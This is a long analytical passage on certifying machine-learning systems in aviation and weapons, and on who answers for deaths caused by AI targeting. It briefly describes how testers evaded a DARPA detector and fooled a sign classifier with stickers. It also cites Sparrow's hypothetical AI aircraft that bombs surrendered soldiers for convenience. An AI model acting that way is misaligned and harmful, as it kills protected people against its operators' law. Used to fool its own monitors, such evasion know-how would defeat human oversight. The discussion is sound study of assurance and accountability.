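| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target | His anonymous testimony | Moderate for him, weak for the army as a whole | Times at which every reviewer opened and approved each file |
| Lavender was wrong about one time in ten | Anonymous accounts of an internal sample | Moderate that officers used the figure, weak that it was right | The sample, the definition of an error and later findings about those people |
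| AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in a day | Named officials on AI's use, anonymous sources on Maven's role | Good that it helped, weak on how much | A list of the targets that software proposed first |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed to the Minab strike | Officials involved in the inquiry | Moderate | The full Pentagon report and Maven's logs |

Assessing human control over decision-support software would require both time stamps and the rates at which reviewers reject wrong and correct proposals. Review time alone is not enough, because an officer can look at a screen for ten minutes without learning anything, or spot a hospital in five seconds. Armies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret during a war, since an enemy who knew what the software overlooked could exploit it. They could still show the logs to a cleared inspector, or publish totals once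 the fighting ended.

Investigators also need to find out who died. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the programme, which Shabibi cites. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, a farm worker named Barakat, who said they were driving home from an olive press. Maven's detection of a vehicle, even if correct, did not establish who was in it. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

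## Whether learning systems can be shown to be predictable

Control over a weapon or an aircraft requires someone to know beforehand what it will do, and logs only record what it did. With conventional software, engineers gain that knowledge largely from written requirements and tests traceable to them. This kind of proof is weaker for systems that use machine learning. Aviation authorities are working out what other evidence to accept. Armies have the same problem, and they also face enemies who try to make their systems less predictable.

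### Behaviour learned from examples

Engineers who want a camera system to find a runway can't write rules for how every runway looks in every light, so they collect photographs, mark the runway in each one and run a training program. The program passes the photographs through a neural network, a chain of simple calculations that may contain millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It compares the network's answers with the correct ones, changes the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. The engineers choose the photographs and the structure of the network, but the training program sets the individual weights.

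*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that DO-178C's links between requirements and code fail for a neural network because its behaviour comes from the training process and the weights, which the requirements don't specify. Checking that the tests have run all the code doesn't help much, because processing a single photograph may run nearly every line, and the network can mistake a motorway for a runway even when the code multiplies the numbers correctly.

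If engineers freeze a network's weights after training, it will normally give the same output for the same input, so the paper goes too far when it suggests otherwise. An engineer might reasonably call this consistency predictable behavior, but a commander or a pilot also needs to know how the network will respond to scenes that nobody has shown it.

Learned software is weakest in unfamiliar scenes. A network trained on dry runways in daylight may fail on a wet runway at dusk, and it will usually still give an answer, sometimes with high confidence. The program that recognised wolves by the snow behind them had the same weakness, and ordinary test pictures did not reveal it. Engineers can add a second program to flag unfamiliar inputs, but they have to tune it on examples too, so it may miss the least familiar inputs.

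### Three billion hours

Testing alone cannot make up for the missing requirements when a failure would be catastrophic. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of completing *T* hours without one is e^(−λT). Testers who want to be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ need that chance to be no more than 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, this gives three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. If one failure occurred during the trial, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network would also make the earlier hours much less useful as evidence, since a new version can lose abilities the old one had.

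Simulators can produce the required flight hours. If 10,000 computers each ran a simulated flight at 100 times normal speed, they would complete three billion hours in 125 days. But the result would apply only to the simulated conditions. If the simulator's designers never thought of a runway half covered by blown sand, the network could pass the whole trial without being tested on one.

Conventional software can't pass a three-billion-hour trial either. Authorities accept it because it has a disciplined development process and an understandable design, but neural networks lack much of this evidence.

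Less strict targets are much easier to meet. The limit for a "major" failure is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and showing that a system meets it takes about 300,000 failure-free hours. The same fleet could log those hours in about five weeks with the system running in the background and controlling nothing. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it proposes to limit how critical a learned system's task may be at first, and this difference helps explain why.

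### What engineers can prove

Mathematical proof can cover every input within a defined range, including inputs no tester tried. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the use of such proof on early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. These networks take in a few numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and advise whether to turn. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to check ten properties of the networks. One property is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

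Reluplex works because each unit in these networks passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the units that output zero are known, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to analyse. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of zero and non-zero outputs, so the program has to rule out enormous groups of them at once. It either proves the property or finds an input that violates it.

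The method works only for properties that can be stated in terms of the system's inputs. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be stated as angles and speeds. Nobody has a precise definition of a bus in terms of the brightness of a million pixels, so a proof cannot establish that a camera system will never misclassify a bus as an armoured vehicle. It can establish narrower properties, such as that slightly brightening one particular picture will not change the classification.

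Engineers can also reduce how much they have to trust the network. ECSS's *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024), a guide for Europe's space industry, covers running learned models inside a "safety cage", in which conventional software monitors the model and replaces an unsafe output with a safe action. If a neural network guided an airliner towards a runway, a simple program could compare the path with the runway's radio guidance beams and break off the landing if they disagreed.

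Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor misses one in 100,000 of the network's dangerous errors. To keep the combined rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the network could make dangerous errors at a rate of:

10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴ per hour

Testers could demonstrate that with about 30,000 failure-free hours, and ordinary certification could cover the monitor. The calculation assumes that the conditions that cause the network to fail do not also cause the monitor to fail. The design also needs a safe alternative, which an airliner usually has because it can climb away and try again.

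### Learning assurance

EASA calls evidence about the training process "learning assurance". The agency set out the method in a concept paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024, and then based its rule-making on that paper. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the process as W-shaped. Conventional development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds stages in the middle for training the model and checking what it has learned.

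For a camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft, for example, developers first define the operational design domain, which might be daylight, visibility above five kilometres and aircraft of certain sizes. They then collect pictures that represent those conditions, label the aircraft in them, and keep separate sets for training and testing. After training, they must estimate how well the model will perform on new pictures and check that small disturbances do not disrupt its output. Finally, they install the model on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because converting it to different hardware can change its output.

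If the model made 100 mistakes on 10,000 independent test pictures, its developers could be about 95% confident that its true error rate was between 0.8% and 1.2%, but only if the pictures in service resemble those in the test. A minute of video at 30 frames a second gives 1,800 pictures, but they may all show a single encounter, so counting every frame as an independent picture would greatly overstate the evidence.

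EASA also wants evidence that the tests cover the whole operational design domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that the agency suggests dividing the domain into small blocks and checking the data in each. Dividing five conditions, such as distance and sun angle, into ten ranges each gives 100,000 blocks. Ten conditions give 10 billion, and filling one block every second would take 317 years. Developers therefore have to argue that some conditions do not matter or do not interact. Even a block with a test picture in it may contain other scenes that the model gets wrong.

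The concept paper sets objectives but leaves much of the method to developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that how to achieve them is an open question, since EASA does not specify the tools or processes. That freedom is sensible while techniques are changing quickly, but applicants can't be sure in advance what EASA will accept.

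### EASA's proposed rules

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The agency classifies AI systems by how much authority they have over a task, and also considers how dangerous a failure would be. The table adds the nearest weapon or military system to each level for comparison, although EASA's rules do not cover these systems.

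| Level | What the AI does | Civil example | Similar military role | Covered by the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Helps a person gather information or decide | Camera points out another aircraft | Maven suggests a target | Yes |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Decides or acts under human oversight | Software changes the route while a pilot watches | Supervised ship's gun | Yes |
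| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Delivery drone flies with nobody watching | Harpy searches for a radar | No |

Level 2 has two forms. In cooperation, the person and the software each do tasks assigned beforehand. In collaboration, they work on a shared goal and can redistribute the tasks as the situation changes. Collaboration is harder for a pilot to supervise, because the pilot also has to keep track of who is doing what.

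In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) expects AI developers and operators to provide explainability, which means giving users and authorities the information they need about a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, in a form that suits the situation. A pilot with ten seconds to avoid another aircraft needs to know where that aircraft is and whether the camera is working. An investigator needs the recorded inputs and the model version.

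The human-factors duties cover training, responsibility, alerts, the ability to override the system, and recovery after it fails. EASA accepts that placing a person in the loop is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions. The experiments on automation bias support EASA's position, since people followed false instructions even with correct gauges in front of them. But an authority asking this question still needs to know how often a supervisor must catch an error for the role to count as realistic.

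EASA told Halldale that the proposal rules out learning during operation in certified environments. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process, while operators monitor the old one for declining performance. Freezing the model during operation removes the most obvious source of unpredictability, but its performance can still decline if its surroundings change, for example when a new kind of drone appears that looks unlike anything in the training pictures.

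In the same article, the European Cockpit Association objected to any rule that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and considers "black box" systems unsuitable. It rightly warns that a model may invent an answer when used outside its design domain. But a ban on every system whose inner workings people cannot follow would rule out most neural networks that process camera images, even where an independent monitor limited the harm they could do.

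The public consultation closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the proposal, so there was no revised text yet. Unmanned Airspace had reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation, but EASA does not appear to have published it. EASA's plan for the project, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects from aircraft design to ground handling.

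EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, while symbolic AI reasons from facts and rules written by people. The new issue also addresses operations where the human user is somewhere else or not present at all. It is guidance for exploring future rules, and the 2025 proposal does not cover such operations.

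Developers can seek approval before the whole framework is finished, because EASA can apply a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* (2022), to individual projects. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said an AI traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service.

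### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it safely. These requirements are close to what campaigners want for weapons, but they do not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain aviation rules, so Article 14 affects airliners through EASA's framework. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links parts of that framework to the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight.

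The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The delay relieves some pressure on EASA, but it doesn't set a date for the aviation rules, which need their own legislation.

The AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EASA's framework may eventually apply to a drone that inspects cables for a power company, but if an army uses a drone with the same camera and neural network to look for tanks, neither the Act nor EASA requires anyone to show that its training images were representative. National weapon reviews and military testing have to check this instead.

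### The American roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, takes a similar but less detailed approach. It recommends starting with low-risk uses and relying on existing aviation rules and industry standards where possible. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which changes during use. An authority can assess a fixed version before it enters service, but would need continuing assurance for a system that keeps changing. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and use it. It is a plan for developing guidance and does not give manufacturers an approved method.

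Both authorities have been waiting for a machine learning equivalent of DO-178C, the standard for ordinary software. In 2019, the American engineering organisation SAE International and its European partner in aviation standards, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee to write one. The document, named both ARP6983 and ED-324, concentrates first on models that developers train offline with labelled examples. It is meant to be used alongside the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and electronics.

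EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft standard from 1 August until mid-September 2025. At an FAA meeting that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* later gave December 2026, and the two organisations do not appear to have published the standard yet. EUROCAE also plans to analyse separately what reinforcement learning would require, with a target of June 2027. Aviation is therefore close to an agreed process for fixed, supervised models but much further from one for software that learns by trial and error.

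### Tests against an enemy

Aviation engineers try to collect pictures that represent the world in which an aircraft will fly. An army can't fully do this for a weapon, because the enemy will change how the battlefield looks once it knows what the weapon recognises.

Paul Scharre gives an example in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a system to detect people while marines walked around it. They then challenged eight marines to approach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. A human guard would probably have noticed the two under the box, who were giggling, but the system had learned to recognise people walking.

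Attackers can also use subtler changes. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made an image classifier read it as a different sign in 85% of video frames from a moving car. They knew the classifier in detail, which an enemy might not. But an enemy who captures a drone can study its software or test disguises against it until one works.

A simple calculation shows how quickly unfamiliar inputs can outweigh good test results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon misidentifies 0.1% of objects of the kinds it met in trials and half of all others. If 1% of what it meets in war is unfamiliar, its overall error rate is:

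0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

That is already six times the 0.1% error rate in the trials. If the enemy raises the share of unfamiliar objects to 20%, the error rate rises to about 10% with no change in the software. More trials with familiar objects would make the 0.1% estimate more certain but would not reveal this increase.

Good military tests therefore need an opposing team that is free to cheat. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic trials against an adaptive enemy, but outsiders cannot judge how well the Pentagon complies. The secrecy that keeps test results from an enemy can also hide a trial that was too easy. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half, to 46. The services still run their own tests, but fewer people outside them can question the results.

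Checklists can make development more disciplined before a trial begins. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (2025), a presentation on assessing AI-enabled systems, describes some for American programme offices, the teams that manage military purchases. One is used to check how rigorously an office has broken broad requirements down into specific ones for developers. A requirement such as "distinguish military trucks from civilian ones" could become separate requirements for different distances, weather and camouflage. As with DO-178C, a completed checklist is evidence about how people developed the system, and it can't replace testing the system on well-camouflaged trucks.

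Armies and aviation authorities also want different things from software updates. EASA wants controlled changes, so that the evidence still applies to the model in service. A commander whose enemy has just started using a new disguise may want a retrained model the same day. Keeping the old model may mean more misidentified targets, but the new one may have faults that nobody has had time to find. A fixed set of difficult tests that runs automatically after every update would catch some of those faults.

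### Limits on the weapon instead of proof about its software

States removed predictability and reliability from the Geneva text in 2026 but kept measures to limit what a weapon can do. Those who think such limits are enough have a strong argument. A commander may not need to know exactly how the recognition software works if the weapon can reach only a small area, for a short time, with one warhead. In the earlier example, cutting the search area from 400 km² to 4 km² reduced the expected errors a hundredfold with the same sensor.

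Limits on where and how long a weapon operates can work like the safety cage. They are simple enough to build with conventional engineering, so testers can examine them separately from the neural network. The commander can then assume that the network will choose the worst target within those limits. In an empty desert containing only enemy tanks, even that choice would not kill a civilian. But if the area also contains an inhabited farmhouse, the worst choice is to attack it, so the commander needs evidence that the software will distinguish the farmhouse from a tank.

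The ICRC wants both limits and predictability. Even with a cap on the damage, a commander may not know whether the weapon will strike a lawful target. The worst-case method partly solves this problem, because she may launch if every possible strike would be lawful. But she has to know what is in the area, and her information may be outdated. The database entry for the school in Minab, for example, was years out of date. She also has to allow for soldiers who might surrender, which makes the method hard to use for any weapon that could target people.

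Limits on area are also less certain than they look on a map. Suppose a loitering munition flies at 100 km/h and carries fuel for 30 minutes. The fuel limit ensures only that it will come down within 50 kilometres of its launch point, a circle of about 7,850 km². Keeping it inside a box of 4 km² depends on navigation, which an enemy may jam or spoof. If its backup navigation drifts by two kilometres an hour, it could be a kilometre off course by the end of the flight, half the width of the box. The commander would need an empty margin around the box, or a weapon that disables itself when its position becomes too uncertain.

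A limit on target type is an even weaker substitute for predictable software, because the software has to enforce the limit. An order to attack only air-defence radars restrains a weapon only if the weapon can tell military radars from civilian ones. If a neural network makes that distinction, the limit is only as reliable as the network. Checking the radar's frequency with conventional electronics would be easier to verify, but an enemy could still draw an attack onto a clinic by placing a decoy transmitter beside it.

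Tight limits on area and time can therefore replace much of the proof about the software where the surroundings are known to be empty and the boundary is reliable. They can't do so near civilians, whose safety depends on the weapon's ability to tell one object from another. An army that wants to use a learning weapon there needs evidence from hard, independent trials, and even good results will apply only until the enemy finds a disguise the testers did not try.

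## Who is responsible when an error kills

Strict testing and tight limits can make wrongful deaths rarer, but some will still happen, and people will want to know who is to blame. Some philosophers argue that if a learning machine made the mistake, it may be unfair to blame anyone. They call this a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for blame.

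### The argument for a gap

The phrase comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if he or she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine knows how it will behave and passes this knowledge to the operator in the manual, so one of them can answer for what it does.
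3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control everything it does.
4. It is therefore unjust to blame either of them for what the machine does as a result of its learning.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down the house is responsible, because everybody knows that candles can start fires. But the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

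A learning rover on Mars photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. Suppose it drives into a hole that looks like easy ground. The operator gave no wrong command, and the programmer's method worked as intended. The rover chose its route using records it made after landing.

The last step of the argument is doubtful because people can know that a machine is dangerous without knowing what it will do next. An operator who knows how often a machine fails can decide whether to use it near people. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't guarantee that a particular machine won't fail, but he concedes that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings.

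The third step also applies less well to a network that stays fixed after training, as EASA proposes to require. Fixing the network narrows the gap but does not close it, because the network can still respond to an unfamiliar scene in ways its makers did not expect.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an advanced AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too much effort. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe even our enemies that much respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

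He considers three candidates:

- The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If the weapon learns, the programmer can't predict its choices either, and Sparrow compares blaming him to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commander accepted a risk by launching the weapon, as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target. Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame the commander once the machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders no longer determine what it does.
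- The machine would have to be capable of suffering before anyone could punish it. If it could suffer as people do, it would deserve the same moral concern as a soldier, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would achieve nothing.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices but do not fully understand them. An army that used these weapons would have to either hold no one responsible for some deaths or punish an officer for something he did not control.

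Sparrow did not think existing weapons had reached this point. He compared them to other long-range weapons, which sometimes go astray but whose users remain responsible. A munition that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle has no reasons of its own for killing the passengers, so under his argument its commander is still responsible. He did anticipate that decision-support systems could make it unclear how much blame a pilot deserves, as when the pilot relies on a computer to tell friend from foe and the computer is wrong.

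### Answering for the risk

One reply is that commanders are responsible for the risks they choose to take. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that he is responsible for the killings they carried out. Kony wanted those killings, but they think an adult with a lawful aim can be responsible too. It is negligent to let a learner driver drive alone, even if he is almost competent. In the same way, an army that releases an almost competent weapon is responsible for what the weapon does.

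Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths are nobody's fault. Suppose engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. If the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere, nobody is to blame. They call the required degree of reliability a tolerance level and argue that governments have a duty to regulate the design and manufacture of autonomous weapons.

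A single death may not show whether a weapon met its tolerance level. If that level is one wrongful strike per 1,000 launches, an army that launches the weapon 2,000 times should expect about two wrongful strikes. Six or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so that many would be good evidence that the weapon was worse than promised or that commanders were using it in the wrong places. Investigators could discover this only if the army had recorded every launch and every mistake.

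The comparison with a bridge is limited because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while civilians near a battle may gain nothing from the weapon that endangers them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) agrees that some gaps are acceptable, but objects that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI in the way engineers have for bridges. Simpson and Müller therefore show that a commander can be responsible for an unpredictable weapon, but not how much risk she may accept.

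An army could also assign responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general who had accepted it for a weapon could not later excuse herself by saying that the weapon's behavior surprised her, and she might demand better tests before accepting.

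Agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy, though. If the general had made every reasonable check, punishing her would fulfil the agreement even though she had done nothing wrong. Her signature alone would not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition either. The proposal works better for duties to explain, apologise, resign or pay, which people often accept for mistakes they did not make.

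### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one. The table lists the gaps they distinguish, with military examples.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone involved has a good excuse | Nobody could have foreseen that the weapon would mistake this bus for an armoured vehicle |
| Moral accountability | People can't explain their own decisions to each other | An officer doesn't know why the software proposed the man she approved as a target |
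| Public accountability | Officials can't explain their decisions to the public | A minister can't answer parliament because a contractor keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't fulfil it | A soldier knows the law but lacks the training to use the system lawfully |

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about gaps in culpability, where no one can fairly be blamed for a death. Learning software can make these gaps worse, but they occurred in large organisations long before AI, because dozens of people can each make a small, excusable contribution to a disaster.

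The distinctions are useful because each gap needs a different remedy. Recording what the officer saw on her screen would help her explain the decision but would not train the soldier. A law making the manufacturer pay for every error would help the victims' families, but the minister might still be unable to explain the attack. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distrust proposals that rely on a single technical or legal fix.

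### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who had little control over the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had ignored problems with clogged filters, and designers had left out information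 the operators needed.

Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had not designed its software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing and had supervised its drivers poorly.

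Vasquez is a difficult case for Elish's theory because she could have watched the road, and few people would excuse a driver who did not. The theory is more convincing as an argument against blaming only the operator than as an argument for excusing the operator entirely. It applies more clearly to the Patriot crew in 2003, who had a minute to check a computer's classification and almost no independent information to check it against.

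An officer who has 20 seconds to approve each target proposed by software is legally responsible for verifying it, and commanders can point to her approval if an attack goes wrong. But the people who set her workload have more influence over how many errors she misses. Requiring human approval can therefore make responsibility seem clearer while assigning it to the wrong person.

### A wrongful death in war

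Suppose an autonomous munition searching for armoured vehicles hits a bus and kills a nurse. Her family might first ask whether this was a war crime.

Criminal responsibility depends on what the people who launched the weapon intended and knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The commander committed a war crime if she released the munition over a bus station in order to kill passengers, but probably not if she took proper care and nobody expected the weapon's error.

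The hardest case is a commander who knows that the weapon often mistakes buses for armoured vehicles and uses it beside a busy road anyway. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person can "wilfully" attack civilians through recklessness. The Rome Statute generally requires someone to intend a result or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, so a reckless commander might escape conviction at the International Criminal Court. The commander could still face charges under national military law, which may punish negligence. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Türkiye are not members of the court.

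The requirement of intent also protects people who make honest mistakes with ordinary weapons. In October 2015, an American gunship crew mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The American military disciplined 16 people but filed no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Autonomy could make unintended attacks more common.

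Prosecutors can also charge a superior under command responsibility. Military commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule fits the nurse's death poorly, because a munition cannot commit a crime and there may be no guilty subordinate. It still applies if an operator commits a crime with the weapon and the commander ignores the crime. Lawmakers could create an offence of failing to control a dangerous weapon, but it would have to cover the commander's own conduct.

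**State responsibility** does not require any individual to be guilty. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and must make full reparation if they violate international law. It can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software for an unlawful strike. But if the commander took all feasible precautions and reasonably believed there were no buses in the area, there may have been no violation, in which case the state would owe no reparation.

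The nurse's family would also struggle to enforce a claim. Usually only their government can bring an international claim against another state, and it needs a court with jurisdiction. If the family sues at home, the courts may have to grant the foreign state immunity. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts should not have heard claims against Germany for crimes its forces committed in the Second World War.

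### Crootof's war torts

In 2016, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should pay compensation for serious violations of international humanitarian law by autonomous weapons, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She called these violations "war torts" to distinguish them from war crimes. A tort is a civil wrong for which the person responsible may have to pay compensation.

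In 2022 she broadened the proposal to cover civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful attacks with any weapon. The nurse's family would then no longer have to prove a violation of the law. The broader proposal also treats all weapons alike. Under a rule limited to autonomous weapons, an army might owe compensation for an autonomous drone's mistake but nothing for the same mistake by a pilot.

Such a rule could encourage armies to be more careful. In the earlier invented example, a weapon searching a small area made 0.02 wrong engagements per mission. If each one killed one civilian and cost the state $250,000 in compensation, the average cost would be:

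0.02 × $250,000 = $5,000 per mission

An army would save money by adding any safeguard that prevented these errors for less than $5,000 per mission. A rich army might instead make the payments and carry on, so war torts could not replace criminal law. War torts would also need governments to accept a duty to pay for their armies' mistakes, and a body that could establish whose weapon had killed the nurse. No state has adopted the full proposal, but it is the most practical answer to the responsibility gap in war because victims can be compensated without first finding a person to blame.

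### Suing the government or the manufacturer

American law allows people to sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but it excludes claims arising from combat activities in time of war. Relatives of passengers killed by the *Vincennes* sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California dismissed both claims. The judges held that the exclusion applied even though Congress had not declared war, and regardless of whether the crew had chosen their target wisely.

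The court protected the companies because it thought soldiers in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they use force against, and letting those people sue the manufacturer would create such a duty indirectly. On this reasoning, the nurse's family could lose even if the munition's software was badly designed. Courts have since disagreed about how far the protection extends to contractors.

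Manufacturers have another defence, which the Supreme Court established six days before the *Vincennes* fired. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the court held by five votes to four that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

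- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the manufacturer warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

This defence makes sense when officials knowingly choose a dangerous design for military reasons, but it is harder to apply to learned software. The Pentagon might specify how accurate a recognition system must be, but it does not specify the weights in the network. A manufacturer that chose its own training pictures might struggle to show that the government had approved the feature that caused the error. The condition about warnings would also give the family's lawyers a reason to ask what the company's tests had revealed, though secrecy could still prevent them from finding out.

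Iran took its claim over the airliner to the International Court of Justice in 1989 and settled with the United States in 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 each, without accepting legal liability. The Navy disciplined nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his service while he commanded the ship.

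### The same death on an airliner

Now suppose the nurse dies on an international flight because a faulty sensor causes the flight computer to push the nose down. The 1999 Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, makes the airline liable when a passenger dies in an accident on board, so her family does not have to prove that anyone intended or foresaw her death.

Since 28 December 2024, an airline has had to pay proven losses of up to 151,880 special drawing rights even if it did nothing wrong. Special drawing rights are an International Monetary Fund unit based on several major currencies, and this amount is worth roughly $200,000. The airline must also pay any losses above that amount unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault. If a court valued the family's losses at one million special drawing rights, the airline would owe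 151,880 regardless of fault and the other 848,120 unless it proved one of these defences.

Families benefit when the airline bears the burden of proof, especially in cases involving automation, because the airline has the training and maintenance records. In return, the convention excludes punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than cover a loss. It generally does not cover domestic flights such as Lion Air 610.

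The family can also sue the manufacturer under product liability law. Depending on the country, they may need to show that the aircraft was defective, but not which engineer made the mistake. In the 737 MAX case, lawyers could argue that relying on one sensor was a design defect and that leaving MCAS out of the manuals was a failure to warn. The European Union's revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, in products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so manufacturers of those products cannot argue that a defect in the code is not a defect in the product.

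The nurse's relatives therefore have two promising claims if she dies on the airliner, and possibly none if she dies on the bus. Much of the difference comes from how the law treats war, not from how autonomous the machine was.

### Boeing and its chief technical pilot

In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the losses of families whose relatives were killed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. In exchange, the families agreed not to seek punitive damages. Most of them settled. In November 2025, the first jury to decide compensation awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reports preparations for a third jury trial on damages.

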